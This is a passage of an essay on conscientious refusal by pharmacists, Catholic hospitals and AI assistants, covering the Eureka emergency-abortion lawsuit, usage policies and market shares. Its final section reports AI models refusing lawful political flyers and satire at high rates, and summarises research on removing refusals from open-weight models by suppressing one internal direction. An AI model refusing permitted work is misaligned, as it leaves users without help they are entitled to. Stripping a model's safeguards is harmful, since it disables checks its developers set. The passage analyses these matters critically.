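Some states protect the refusal. South Dakota lets a pharmacist decline to dispense a drug that he has reason to think would be used to cause an abortion or destroy an unborn child, and shields him from lawsuits and discipline. If he works alone, the patient has to travel. In Minnesota, according to WORLD's *Minnesota appeals court sides with woman seeking emergency contraceptive*, Badeaux's lawyers cited a milder policy of the state's pharmacy board that let pharmacists object to personally dispensing emergency contraception. The policy did not protect him from liability under the Human Rights Act.

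Washington, like Illinois in 2005, places the duty to dispense on the pharmacy. An individual pharmacist may decline if a colleague serves the customer. Professional codes can set similar expectations without specifying who must dispense. Under Alberta's code, for example, an objecting pharmacist should help the patient get the service elsewhere in time and organise the practice so that the objection does not jeopardise care.

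Washington's rule works well in a pharmacy with several pharmacists on each shift. It fails when one pharmacist works alone, because it protects his right to step aside but still requires his employer to supply the drug. The employer can pay a second pharmacist, replace the first or break the rule. Alito cited pharmacists' associations that expected few pharmacies to pay for a second pharmacist. Of the two pharmacists in the case, Margo Thelen had to move to a different pharmacy because her employer could not accommodate her, and Rhonda Mesler expected to have to leave the state.

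Arrangements for a colleague to come in are cheaper, but they break down easily. In Menomonie the manager could not get to the shop, and in McGregor the colleague's arrival depended on the snow. The McGregor pharmacy's owner had agreed with Badeaux in 2015 that another pharmacist would come in the same day or the next, or that they would transfer the prescription. A woman who needs a drug quickly is already worse off if she has to wait until the next day, and in a town with one pharmacy she has to travel to use a transferred prescription.

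The Ninth Circuit also mentioned that a pharmacy could have a second pharmacist available by telephone. Where state law allows it, a pharmacist in another town could check the prescription remotely and counsel the patient, and an assistant could hand over the packet, so the objector would take no direct part. He might still feel responsible if he is in charge of the pharmacy, and the arrangement would not work if he is the only person there.

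An owner with nobody else to fill the prescription could also close the pharmacy. Washington's regulator accepted that some might, but said the gap could be temporary because a new operator might take over. Alito answered that new pharmacies do not appear overnight, and that a closure would disrupt the supply of every medicine, whereas a referral affects only a handful of drugs. Customers in Olympia could go to another pharmacy, but in a town like McGregor, people with diabetes or heart disease would lose their only pharmacy too. The duty to dispense is therefore most useful in towns with one pharmacy, where enforcing it could also do the most damage.

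### How many people have only one pharmacy

Most Americans live close to a pharmacy. Berenbrok and colleagues (2022), in *Access to community pharmacies*, mapped homes and pharmacies across the country and found that 48 per cent of people lived within a mile of a pharmacy and 89 per cent within five miles. About 3.5 per cent, or between 11 and 12 million people, lived more than ten miles away. These figures cover only the distance to the nearest pharmacy, so they understate how many people a single refusal could leave without a supplier close by. A woman whose nearest pharmacist refuses needs the second nearest, or the third if that one also refuses.

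The number of suppliers also changes. Guadamuz and colleagues (2024), in *More US Pharmacies Closed Than Opened In 2018–21*, found that 29 per cent of the retail pharmacies operating between 2010 and 2020 had closed by 2021. Chains involved in the three court cases have also closed shops. Kmart has almost disappeared, Shopko closed its shops within months of Anderson's drive, and Rite Aid, which ran one of the alternatives near Ralph's, shut its last shops in 2025. Other companies took over some of the premises, but an objector who once had several competitors nearby may now have fewer.

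There is no official count of refusals, and complaints are a poor substitute because they miss customers who go elsewhere or give up. Washington's regulator had received 24 complaints about Ralph's since 2006 and had dismissed 21 on procedural grounds. Badeaux testified to only three earlier refusals in a career of about forty years, according to MPR News' *Trial begins for emergency contraception denial in Aitkin County* (2022). That suggests refusals are rare even where the pharmacist objects, though women who knew his views may not have asked him.

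One of those earlier customers wanted Plan B in 2015 but changed her mind after Badeaux explained his beliefs. Her mother complained to the owner. The customer may have found his reasons persuasive, or she may have been too embarrassed to persist. A count of women who did not get the drug would include her in either case.

In *Religion and conscientious objection*, Davidson and colleagues (2010) surveyed 668 pharmacists in Nevada about their willingness to dispense five kinds of drug, including emergency contraception and fertility treatment. Almost 6 per cent said they would do as Noesen did and neither dispense nor transfer a prescription for at least one of them. The survey covered only one state, and it recorded what pharmacists expected to do rather than actual refusals.

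Test calls come closer to what customers experience. *Pharmacy communication to adolescents and their physicians regarding access to emergency contraception* (Wilkinson et al., 2012) reports on calls to 943 pharmacies in five American cities by people posing as 17-year-olds or as doctors. Four in five pharmacies had the drug that day, and the law at the time let 17-year-olds buy it without a prescription. But staff told 19 per cent of the supposed teenagers that they could not have it at all, and told only 3 per cent of the supposed doctors that a 17-year-old could not. The study mainly measured mistakes about the age limit, which no longer exists, so it doesn't show how many pharmacists refuse on grounds of conscience. It shows that customers can lose access for other reasons, even in a city with many pharmacies.

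### Buying over the counter, by post or online

Levonorgestrel is now on open sale, so the woman who asked for Plan B in 2015 could try a supermarket or order a packet to keep at home. A daily contraceptive pill, Opill, has been sold without a prescription in the United States since 2024. It contains a different hormone from most prescription pills and doesn't suit everyone, but it would give someone in Renz's position another option.

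These changes would have helped Anderson less. Her drug still needs a prescription, and she already had one. A telehealth appointment can replace a trip to the clinic, but the patient still has to get the drug. Mail order would have had to arrive in less than a day to beat the wait at her local pharmacy, in a week when a snowstorm was forecast. It works well for pills that someone takes every month and can order early, but badly for a drug needed unexpectedly, unless the patient bought it beforehand.

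Some people can't easily use either route. A teenager may have no bank card, or live with parents who open the post. A woman with a violent partner may not want a parcel to arrive. Others can't afford the full price of a drug their insurance would cover at the pharmacy. The drugs at issue also go beyond contraception. The Ninth Circuit noted evidence that pharmacies in Washington had refused, for various reasons, to supply Valium, HIV-related medicines, syringes for diabetics, and insulin, which a diabetic who has run out needs the same day.

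### When a refusal becomes more than an inconvenience

The three cases separate distance from delay, which usually go together.

| | Menomonie | Olympia | McGregor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next supplier | A Wal-Mart willing to fill the prescription | 1.9 miles away, with more than 30 within five miles | More than an hour's drive away |
| Usual or actual cost to the customer | Two days' delay and a missed dose | A short trip | About 100 miles in winter, but no extra delay |
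| Why the objector lost | He blocked the transfer | The state may bind every pharmacy | He refused because of a possible pregnancy |

For emergency contraception, it is better to consider delay first, because levonorgestrel loses about a third of its effect if a woman waits a day. A refusal that delays her by a day is therefore more than an inconvenience, however near the next pharmacy is. A ten-minute delay is only an inconvenience, unless the encounter discourages her from trying elsewhere. With a monthly prescription, a day's delay may not matter if she asks a week before she runs out.

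Delay can't be the only measure, however, because Anderson was not delayed. She had to drive a long way in bad weather without knowing whether she would get the drug. An hour on a dry road might be a tolerable burden for someone with a car who needs to make the trip once. The same drive in snow is risky enough that a careful person would normally put it off, and Anderson could not put it off for long. A patient who had to make the trip every month would have a strong complaint even in summer.

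A regulator could set a maximum distance in miles for convenience, but no single number would suit every case, so it would have to make exceptions for urgent drugs and for people who cannot travel. A workable rule might let a pharmacist step aside only after he has confirmed that someone else will supply the drug before the delay reduces its effect, and by a route this customer can use. Noesen would have failed that test at once, while Ralph's would usually have passed it. Badeaux would have failed on the evening of 21 January, when he could not promise that his colleague would arrive, but would have passed if he had arranged for the pharmacy to deliver the drug from Brainerd at its own expense.

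These courts relied on a professional standard, a licensing rule and a law against discrimination, so none of them needed to find that a refusal was coercive. Each of these grounds can apply in a city as well as in a small town. The lack of another pharmacy made being refused much harder on Anderson than a refusal at Ralph's would have been on most customers. That is a reason for the state to make sure that somebody supplies the drug, and for the pharmacist to do more than step aside, but it does not make Badeaux's phone call a demand.

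## Religious hospitals that are the only provider in a region

Catholic hospitals require staff to follow their religious rules as a condition of working there, so doctors have to refuse prohibited services even if they think the refusal is wrong. By contrast, when a pharmacist objects to a drug, a willing colleague can usually dispense it.

### What the bishops forbid

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) writes these rules, the *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (the Directives). The seventh edition (2025) bars abortion from conception onwards, sterilisation for birth control, in vitro fertilisation and assisted suicide, and tells hospitals not to promote or condone contraception. Doctors may treat a pregnant woman's serious illness if the treatment cannot safely wait, even if the fetus will die, so they may remove a cancerous womb. But the bishops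 count a procedure as an abortion if its only immediate effect is to remove a living fetus before it could survive outside the womb, even when continuing the pregnancy endangers the woman.

The bishops also bar staff from referring a patient elsewhere for a forbidden procedure, although the conventional compromise requires that referral. If she finds another hospital herself, staff should help to transfer her safely. In a city she can probably do so with a few phone calls, but a woman whose only local hospital is Catholic may need a doctor's help to find one far away that will take her.

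*Changes in the Seventh Edition of the Ethical and Religious Directives* (Knoblach, 2025) identifies the section on gender medicine as the most substantive addition to the directives. Catholic hospitals may not provide treatment meant to give a patient the sexual characteristics of the opposite sex. The bishops also added that hospitals will not help patients refuse food and drink in order to end their lives. In *Bishops' updated directives revise language and guidance* (Catholic Health World, 2025), an ethicist at the Catholic Health Association says the changes reflect established church teaching.

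The Directives become binding in a diocese when its bishop enacts them, as Minnesota's bishops did in February 2026, according to Zeale (2026). Hospitals must then require every employee, and every doctor with permission to practise there, to follow them.

The hospital refuses the patient outright, but it lets doctors practise there on the condition that they withhold care that the bishops forbid. An obstetrician in a county with one maternity unit has to accept that condition, move away or stop delivering babies. She is in much the same position as the woman who must see the pastor, so the hospital may be coercing her even if it does not coerce her patients. On a moralised view of coercion, we would first have to decide whether the hospital owes her a post on other terms.

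### How secular hospitals come under the Directives

A Catholic institution must apply the Directives in full to whatever it acquires, governs or manages, so a merger or lease can end services that a hospital had always provided. In 1995 the city of Austin, Texas, leased its public hospital, Brackenridge, to a Catholic system. Sterilisations continued there for some years under a special arrangement, until the bishops tightened their rules on such partnerships.

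The restrictions can also outlast Catholic ownership. When the private equity firm Cerberus bought six Catholic hospitals in Massachusetts in 2010, it agreed that they would keep following the Directives. The archdiocese could still say that it had sold the hospitals only on terms it could accept, but an investment firm with no conscientious objection of its own was now enforcing a refusal that began as a religious order's act of conscience.

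### How many people depend on a Catholic hospital

The number of Catholic hospitals grew by 28 per cent between 2001 and 2020, according to Cartwright, Bullington and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and County-Level Distribution of Births in Catholic Hospitals in the US*. By 2020 they had at least one in six American hospital beds, the Center for American Progress notes in *Catholic Hospital Mergers Pose Growing Threat to Abortion Access*, which argues against further mergers. KFF Health News found that 16 per cent of hospital births are in Catholic-run hospitals. The share exceeds 30 per cent in ten states and reaches half in Washington.

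National shares don't show much about who has an alternative. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, pays extra to "sole community hospitals". The simplest way to qualify is to be more than 35 miles from a similar hospital. Community Catalyst's *The Growth of Catholic Health Systems* (2020) counted 52 sole community hospitals that operated under Catholic restrictions. That count can miss places where the only other hospital does not deliver babies.

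A broader measure gives a much larger number. Truthout's *Nearly 2 in 5 Women of Reproductive Age May Be Stuck* describes research published in JAMA Network Open in 2020, which used patients' discharge records to estimate Catholic hospitals' market share in almost every county. The share was high in 35.3 per cent of counties, where 38.7 per cent of women of reproductive age lived. But "high" meant anything over 20 per cent, so a county could qualify even if nearly four in five patients went to other hospitals. These women are more likely than others to encounter a religious restriction, but the headline exaggerates how many are stuck with one. The researchers also found that the hospital networks of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces included proportionally fewer Catholic hospitals than the counties did, so the plans did not make the restriction worse on average.

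Religious hospitals, most of them Catholic, have the majority of acute-care beds in 17 of California's 58 counties.

### What Catholic ownership changes

Elaine Hill, David Slusky and Donna Ginther (Journal of Health Economics, 2019) used changes in hospital ownership to estimate how Catholic control affects care. They found that it reduced tubal ligations per bed, the usual operation for sterilising women, by 31 per cent. Caesarean deliveries, which the bishops permit, did not change significantly, so it is unlikely that the hospitals were simply treating fewer maternity patients.

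The study counted operations in hospitals and did not follow the women who were refused. Some may have had the operation elsewhere, and others may have chosen another hospital from the start. The study therefore shows that Catholic hospitals sterilise fewer women, but not how many women wanted the operation and never had it.

Even for a woman who can go elsewhere, the refusal may mean more than an extra journey. A surgeon can tie her tubes in a few minutes during a Caesarean delivery. If the hospital forbids it, she needs a second operation, with a second anaesthetic, while caring for a newborn. She could avoid this by giving birth at another hospital, but only if she knows about the restriction in time.

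Many American women whose hospital is Catholic do not know that it is. In *Do women know whether their hospital is Catholic?* (2018), Wascher and colleagues asked a national sample of American women about the hospital they would use for reproductive care. Of those whose hospital was Catholic, 37 per cent did not identify it as Catholic, whereas only 7 per cent of the other women were wrong about theirs. Even a woman who knows that her hospital is Catholic may not know that its surgeons will not tie a patient's tubes.

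### Emergency care in Eureka

St. Joseph Hospital in Eureka, on California's far northern coast, belongs to the Catholic system Providence. On 30 September 2024, the state sued the hospital for refusing emergency abortions. The attorney general's office called it the first suit against a hospital under California's Emergency Services Law, according to the news site CalMatters (Hwang, 2024).

The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office gives the state's account of two women whose waters broke before a fetus could survive outside the womb. The pregnancy then almost always fails, and the woman risks infection and haemorrhage until it ends, so doctors normally offer to end it. One of the women, whom the state calls Jane Roe, had this complication three times in 2021 and 2022. Each time, according to the state, the hospital's policy prevented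 her doctors from ending the pregnancy because she was not close enough to death, and she suffered a serious haemorrhage. In July 2023 her doctor asked the hospital's leaders to reconsider or clarify the policy. They promised to follow up but, the state says, never did.

Anna Nusslock arrived at the hospital on 23 February 2024, fifteen weeks pregnant with twins, bleeding and in severe pain. Her doctors told her that the pregnancy could not survive, but the hospital would not let them end it. They sent her by car to Mad River Community Hospital, about 12 miles away, and a nurse offered her a bucket and towels in case something happened on the way. Mad River then treated her.

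Mad River was due to close its maternity unit on 31 October 2024, a month after the state sued. The closure left St. Joseph with the only maternity unit in Humboldt County. A woman in Nusslock's condition would now have to travel much farther for care, though St. Joseph's policy had not become stricter.

The state's case does not depend on that closure. California requires any hospital with an emergency department to treat a patient whose condition could seriously endanger her health without immediate attention. The hospital may transfer her for a non-medical reason only after giving her enough care that the move will not create a medical hazard. If the state is right about Nusslock's condition, the journey to Mad River was part of the danger, so Mad River's willingness to treat her was no defence.

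In October 2024 the hospital agreed to follow the Emergency Services Law while the case continued, without admitting liability. The local bishop, Robert Vasa, then wrote that the agreement would violate the Directives. Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site, reported that Vasa's letter allowed a Catholic hospital to end such a pregnancy only if both mother and child were otherwise certain to die. This seems narrower than the national bishops' exception for treating a serious illness. On Pettit's account of domination, patients in the county are exposed to the bishop's power even when he reads the rules generously, because they have no say in how he reads them.

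The hospital asked Judge Timothy Canning to release it from the agreement, though Providence (2025) described the request as a motion for clarification. Canning had already refused to dismiss the suit, and in August 2025 he ruled that the hospital must keep to the agreement. North Coast Journal reported that under his ruling the hospital could still argue later that the First Amendment protects its policy.

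At a hearing on 10 December 2025, the state asked for an injunction ordering the hospital to provide emergency care. The hospital's lawyers answered that neither woman had a medical emergency while in its care, and that the injunction would force it to perform elective abortions. Providence also maintains that state and federal agencies found no violations relating to patient care. In February 2026, before Canning had ruled, the two sides began settlement talks. They were still negotiating that May, Lost Coast Outpost reported, and Canning set another conference for 22 June. By then no court had decided whether the hospital's treatment of the two women broke the law. The National Women's Law Center has brought a separate suit for Nusslock.

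### Whether a hospital can have a conscience

The bishops say Catholic hospitals have an "institutional conscience" that comes from their identity as a ministry. Wicclair based the intensive-care doctor's exemption on guilt and loss of self-respect, which a hospital cannot feel, so a hospital's claim has to rest on the people responsible for it.

One version of the claim is based on the hospital's mission. Religious orders founded many of these hospitals to care for the sick as their faith required, and donors gave money for that purpose. On this view, forcing such a hospital to perform abortions would turn it into something its founders and donors would never have built. Another version is based on freedom of association, the right to form an organisation around shared beliefs. On this version, people who disagree with those beliefs can work somewhere else.

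Both arguments fit a small hospital run by nuns better than a chain that employs tens of thousands of people of every religion and none. The bishops say that many non-Catholics join in the work. In a region with one hospital, a nurse may work there because she has nowhere else to practise, so her job is poor evidence that she shares the hospital's mission.

The bishops also hold that professionals and patients who use Catholic health care "accept its public commitment" to the Church's understanding of human dignity. This is reasonable for a patient who chose the hospital knowing its rules, but it is hard to apply to someone who did not know the hospital was Catholic, and harder still to someone who came by ambulance to the county's only emergency department.

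Critics add that Catholic hospitals depend largely on public money. Medicare and Medicaid pay for much of their care, and as charities they pay no tax on most of their income. A hospital can reply that the government is buying particular treatments, which it delivers, and that no charity has to provide everything. This reply is fair where the money also supports a secular competitor, but weaker for a sole community hospital, which receives extra payments because the region depends on it. Those payments resemble the privileges that carriers once accepted in return for a duty to serve.

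Congress has sided with the hospitals. In 1972 a federal judge ordered St. Vincent's Hospital, which had the only maternity department in Billings, Montana, to allow a woman's sterilisation during her Caesarean delivery. In 1973 Congress passed the Church Amendment, under which accepting certain federal funds does not oblige a hospital to make its facilities available for sterilisations or abortions that it forbids on religious or moral grounds. The judge then lifted the order. Congress knew that a hospital could be the only one available but made no exception for such cases. Many states go further, and sixteen prohibit suits against hospitals for refusing to sterilise patients, according to KFF Health News.

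Respect for conscience also supports the claims of doctors willing to provide care that a hospital refuses. A doctor may believe it is gravely wrong to send a bleeding patient away, yet the hospital makes her do it. The Church Amendment stops a hospital from dismissing her for performing abortions elsewhere, but it gives her no right to perform them there. In the Eureka case, the state also argues that the hospital's policy breaks California's ban on the corporate practice of medicine, which is meant to keep companies from making doctors' clinical decisions.

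Zimmerman's prevention test implies that a hospital does more than withhold its own help when it stops a willing doctor from treating a patient. The hospital can answer that it controls only its own rooms and staff, and that the doctor may open a clinic. That answer is good for contraception but less convincing for a haemorrhage, which may require an operating theatre, an anaesthetist and a supply of blood that no doctor can assemble alone.

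### A religious hospital or none

Defenders of Catholic hospitals argue that the realistic alternative in many places is no hospital. The bishops make a similar point about mergers, which they think can sometimes preserve "the presence of any health care facility at all" in an area. If that is right, the patient is better off with a hospital that refuses a few services than with none.

Humboldt County partly supports this argument, since the maternity unit that closed there was the secular one. By 2022, more than half of America's rural hospitals did not deliver babies. A Catholic system that keeps a unit open in such a place provides prenatal care and safe deliveries to many more women than it refuses.

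But the argument also requires that the hospital would be likely to close, or stop delivering babies, if the law made it provide the disputed care, and that nobody else would be willing to take over. St. Joseph stayed open after it agreed to follow the Emergency Services Law, and Providence told Lost Coast Outpost in 2026 that the hospital complied with both the law and the Directives. This suggests that a duty limited to emergencies need not cause a hospital to close. It is weaker evidence about a permanent order, or about a duty to perform ordinary sterilisations, which the bishops could not accept under any reading of their rules.

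What would have happened without the merger also varies from case to case. If a Catholic system rescues a bankrupt hospital that no one else wants, the women who lose access to sterilisation there would otherwise have lost the whole hospital. If it outbids a secular buyer, they would otherwise have kept both the hospital and access to sterilisation. The average fall in sterilisations that Hill and her co-authors measured does not show which case applies to a given merger, but a regulator who sees the rival bids can sometimes tell.

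### Merger conditions, disclosure and separate units

California requires the attorney general's consent before a non-profit hospital or nursing home changes hands, and the consent can carry conditions. In October 2026, for example, *Attorney General Bonta Conditionally Approves Sale of St. Elizabeth Care Center* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced protections for residents when Providence sold a nursing home to a for-profit company. In a hospital merger, the attorney general can use the same power to preserve sterilisations or emergency abortions that would otherwise end. But the power applies only at the time of a sale, so it does little about a hospital that has been Catholic for generations. Conditions can also cause disputes. In the Eureka case, the state has had to argue that conditions of consent from 2015 do not excuse the hospital from the emergency law.

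Requiring disclosure burdens hospitals less and leaves them free to refuse. A 2023 Colorado law requires hospitals to tell patients which reproductive, gender-related and end-of-life services they withhold for non-medical reasons. This would help the woman planning a Caesarean in Denver, who can book a different hospital, and some rural patients who can arrange to give birth elsewhere. But someone whose waters break at fifteen weeks has no time to use the information, and disclosure does not help patients who have no other hospital within reach. It may also come too late to influence a merger. Erin Fuse Brown, a specialist in health-care consolidation, told KFF Health News that ordinary people find it hard to see why a takeover matters as long as the hospital stays open.

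A separately run unit within the hospital can restore the service. After the bishops tightened their rules, the city of Austin took back the fifth floor of Brackenridge and had a state university's medical branch run it as an independent women's hospital, which opened in 2004. Patients could again have a sterilisation immediately after giving birth, and the Catholic system did not have to perform it.

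The current Directives leave less room for such arrangements. A Catholic institution may not establish, manage or set up the finances of a body that performs forbidden procedures, nor may it make its facilities available for them or benefit from the revenue. Someone else must therefore own the space, hire the staff and cover any losses. Austin could do this because the city owned the building and had enough births to keep a second unit busy. Humboldt County could not keep two maternity units open even though both already existed. It could more easily pay for a clinic that offers contraception and planned sterilisations, but a woman who starts to haemorrhage at night would still need the hospital.

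## AI assistants and refusals that many people share

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks on a computer. Someone whose assistant refuses a request can try another within a minute, whereas a woman in Humboldt County cannot choose another maternity unit. Users can still run out of alternatives if the main assistants all refuse the same request, as the woman in the city would if all six pharmacies refused to sell her the pill.

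### Three companies with most of the users

OpenAI's ChatGPT drew 56.6 per cent of worldwide web visits to seven large assistants in October 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Google's Gemini drew 24.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 11.7 per cent, giving the three companies a combined 93 per cent. These figures exclude mobile apps, assistants inside other products, such as Meta AI, and large Chinese assistants such as Doubao. By monthly users, the same three companies had 84 per cent in May, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*.

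The shares change quickly. ChatGPT's share of visits fell from 76.5 per cent in February 2025 to 53.7 per cent in May 2026, while Claude's rose from 1.4 per cent to 11.7 per cent by October. Few users seem to have abandoned ChatGPT, since its visits stayed roughly level over the past year while its rivals grew. But the rivals' growth shows that people can easily start using another assistant.

Claude is much stronger among businesses than among consumers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. The estimate is a year old, but the same three companies lead in it, in a different order.

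### Taking a request elsewhere

When an assistant refuses a request, the user can take it to a rival, often for free, and keep using the first assistant for everything else. EMARKETER reports that consumers already switch between assistants, much as they do between streaming services.

A business that loses its whole account is in a worse position. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how Anthropic cut off a company called Belo, leaving 60 employees without a tool they relied on. Anthropic cited a breach of its usage policy but didn't say which rule Belo had broken, and the company could appeal only through an online form. Refusing a request would have blocked one task, but the ban blocked every task Belo had given to Claude, presumably including many that nobody at Anthropic objected to. A company that has built its software around one model also has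 to rewrite and retest its instructions before it can switch. Its supplier may therefore be dominant for days or weeks, even if the company had several to choose from at the start.

Open-weight models give users another way around a shared refusal. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot switch that copy off. The copy still refuses what the model was trained to refuse, but users can remove many of these refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that one pattern of internal activity largely controlled refusals in each of 13 open models, and that suppressing it made the models answer most of the requests they had refused.

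Making such a change takes some skill, and the largest open models won't run on an ordinary laptop. They are a practical alternative for a programmer with a rented server, but someone who uses an assistant on a phone needs another company to offer the altered model as a finished service. Menlo Ventures estimated that open models made up only 11 per cent of businesses' model use in 2025.

### What the usage policies forbid

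Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46 and the start-up Writer's 14. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation and 26 banned harassment, but only nine mentioned political content, eight medical advice and seven surveillance. Klyman counted a restriction only if a policy named it in nearly the same words as others did, so a short policy with a broad ban on harmful uses could forbid as much as a long one.

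Developers have since revised their rules, sometimes in different directions. OpenAI's October 2025 revision barred political campaigning and lobbying, as well as tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved. Anthropic had relaxed its ban on political content that September but still forbade users to deceive voters. Someone writing an honest campaign leaflet could therefore break OpenAI's rules while complying with Anthropic's. Anthropic also forbade domestic surveillance, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Denies Federal Agencies Use of Claude for Surveillance Tasks* reports that the company turned down contractors working for federal law enforcement. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited sexually explicit material made for gratification but allowed exceptions to its rules for educational, scientific and artistic work. All three companies forbade fraud and the sexual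 exploitation of children, and few people would want any assistant to allow either.

### Which lawful requests the models refuse

A usage policy binds the user, and a model may refuse more or less than the policy requires. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reports a test of ten models from six developers. Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions, and one of the models tested was Meta's.

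In March 2026 the researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical poem criticising leaders or institutions in ten places. Five of these, including Thailand, China and Saudi Arabia, actively punish such criticism, while the other five, including Japan and the United States, do not. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, which strongly protects free expression.

| Model | Refused, places that permit criticism | Refused, places that punish it |
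|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| Average of all ten | 14% | 34% |

The open-weight Llama and DeepSeek models refused about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, so an unmodified open model may not help someone trying to get around a refusal.

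Google's two models behaved very differently. If Google's developers objected on grounds of conscience to criticising the king of Thailand, they would presumably have trained both models to refuse. Some models also cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about President Trump. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and that it cannot tell what caused the differences. Some of these refusals may well be accidents of training, in which case the developer has no objection of conscience to weigh against the user's interest in getting an answer.

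The researchers used the models through cloud services with extra safety filters turned off, so people using the ordinary apps may have seen more refusals or different ones. They also tested only in English, and developers have since released newer models.

### How often every assistant refuses

The number of people whom no assistant will help depends on whether assistants refuse the same requests, so it can't be worked out from each model's refusal rate alone. Suppose three assistants each refuse 10 per cent of a class of lawful requests. If their refusals are independent, the chance that all three refuse a given request is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If they refuse exactly the same requests, it is 10 per cent, a hundred times as high. Someone refused by the first assistant has a 90 per cent chance of getting help from the second if refusals are independent, but no chance if they are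 identical.

Most markets are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a shared rule makes all three assistants refuse 5 per cent of requests, and each refuses another 5 per cent for reasons of its own. The share of requests that all three refuse is then just over 5 per cent, almost entirely because of the shared rule. Adding a fourth assistant that follows the same rule would hardly reduce that share, so more competition helps only if some competitor would accept requests that the others refuse.

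By the Board's figures, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which come from the three companies with the most users, refused 24, 30 and 59 per cent of the requests about places that punish criticism. If those refusals were independent, all three models would have refused the same request about 4 per cent of the time. The true figure could be anything from zero to 24 per cent, because GPT-5.2 refused only 24 per cent. All three might have refused a Thai student in Sydney who wanted a flyer against the king, but the student could have got one from Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 Fast.

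The student would have had more trouble with a satirical poem depicting violence against the king. The ten models refused more than nine in ten requests for satire or argument involving violence, wherever the target was. Refusals at such high rates must overlap. If three assistants each refuse 92 per cent of requests, they accept at most 24 per cent between them, even if they never accept the same one, so all three refuse the same 76 per cent or more.

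### Being turned away everywhere for the same reason

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman (2022) explain in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* why this kind of overlap matters morally. They discuss automated decisions, such as when screening software rejects job applicants because of a meaningless quirk in its training data. In their view, an arbitrary rejection by one employer does not usually wrong the applicant, who can apply to others. But if many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, the quirk can shut the same person out of much of the job market, a loss too great for a meaningless reason to justify. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

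Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of the problem in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divide the rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For the three assistants that each refuse 10 per cent, this ratio is 1 if their refusals are independent and 100 if they coincide.

This argument supports much of the common view without claiming that anyone coerces the user. A refusal that is acceptable from one provider can be objectionable when all of them make it, because the loss that needs justifying is larger. The argument also works when each provider acts independently, a case that is difficult for both Garnett's account of coercion and Pettit's account of group domination.

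The argument requires the shared reason to be a poor one. If every assistant refuses to help someone make nerve gas, the shared reason is good, and a few random exceptions would be a disaster. Refusals of conscience are a harder case, because a conviction can matter a great deal to the refuser without seeming a good reason to anyone else. The stakes may also be lower for the student, who can write his own flyer, than for the applicant in Creel and Hellman's example, who needs someone else to hire her.

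Sometimes several providers rely on one outside firm's decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Goodstack to check whether nonprofits qualify for discounts. An organisation that Goodstack turns down may lose the discount at both companies, although it can still buy both assistants at full price. Holy Sexuality, a Christian nonprofit, sued OpenAI and Goodstack over OpenAI's 20 per cent discount (*Complaint*, 2025).

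### Judgement, law and agreement

When every assistant refuses a request, the reason makes little difference to the user, but it affects whom she can fairly blame and what anyone could do about the refusals.

Developers may reach the same judgement independently. The 26 policies that banned harassment needn't have involved coordination, since most companies wouldn't want customers to use their product to torment people. Developers also borrow one another's rules. Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the licence Meta had written for its Llama 2 model, which includes a list of forbidden uses. Each developer can still truthfully say, as each of the six pharmacists could, that it answers only for its own decision. But a developer who knows that all the others refuse also knows that its own refusal will leave the user with no provider.

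In other cases, assistants refuse because of the law. Chinese guidance of February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including content that subverts state power. Someone who gets the same refusal from every Chinese assistant for that reason has a complaint mainly against the government. The refusals the Board recorded are harder to excuse on legal grounds. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarch when it refused a request for a flyer, though the request came from Australia and the computers running the models were mostly in the United States.

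Finally, companies may agree to act alike. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (So, 2026, *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach*). Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up, and leaders of the other three companies had supported him. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety.

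The plaintiffs in the suit support any company's independent decision to slow down for safety's sake, and object only to the companies doing it together. That distinction would also apply to refused requests, though the suit is not about them. American antitrust law makes a similar distinction. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that customers cannot sue competing companies merely for behaving alike, without facts that suggest an agreement. A good motive does not necessarily make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding, and rejected the society's defence that competition on price would lead to unsafe work.

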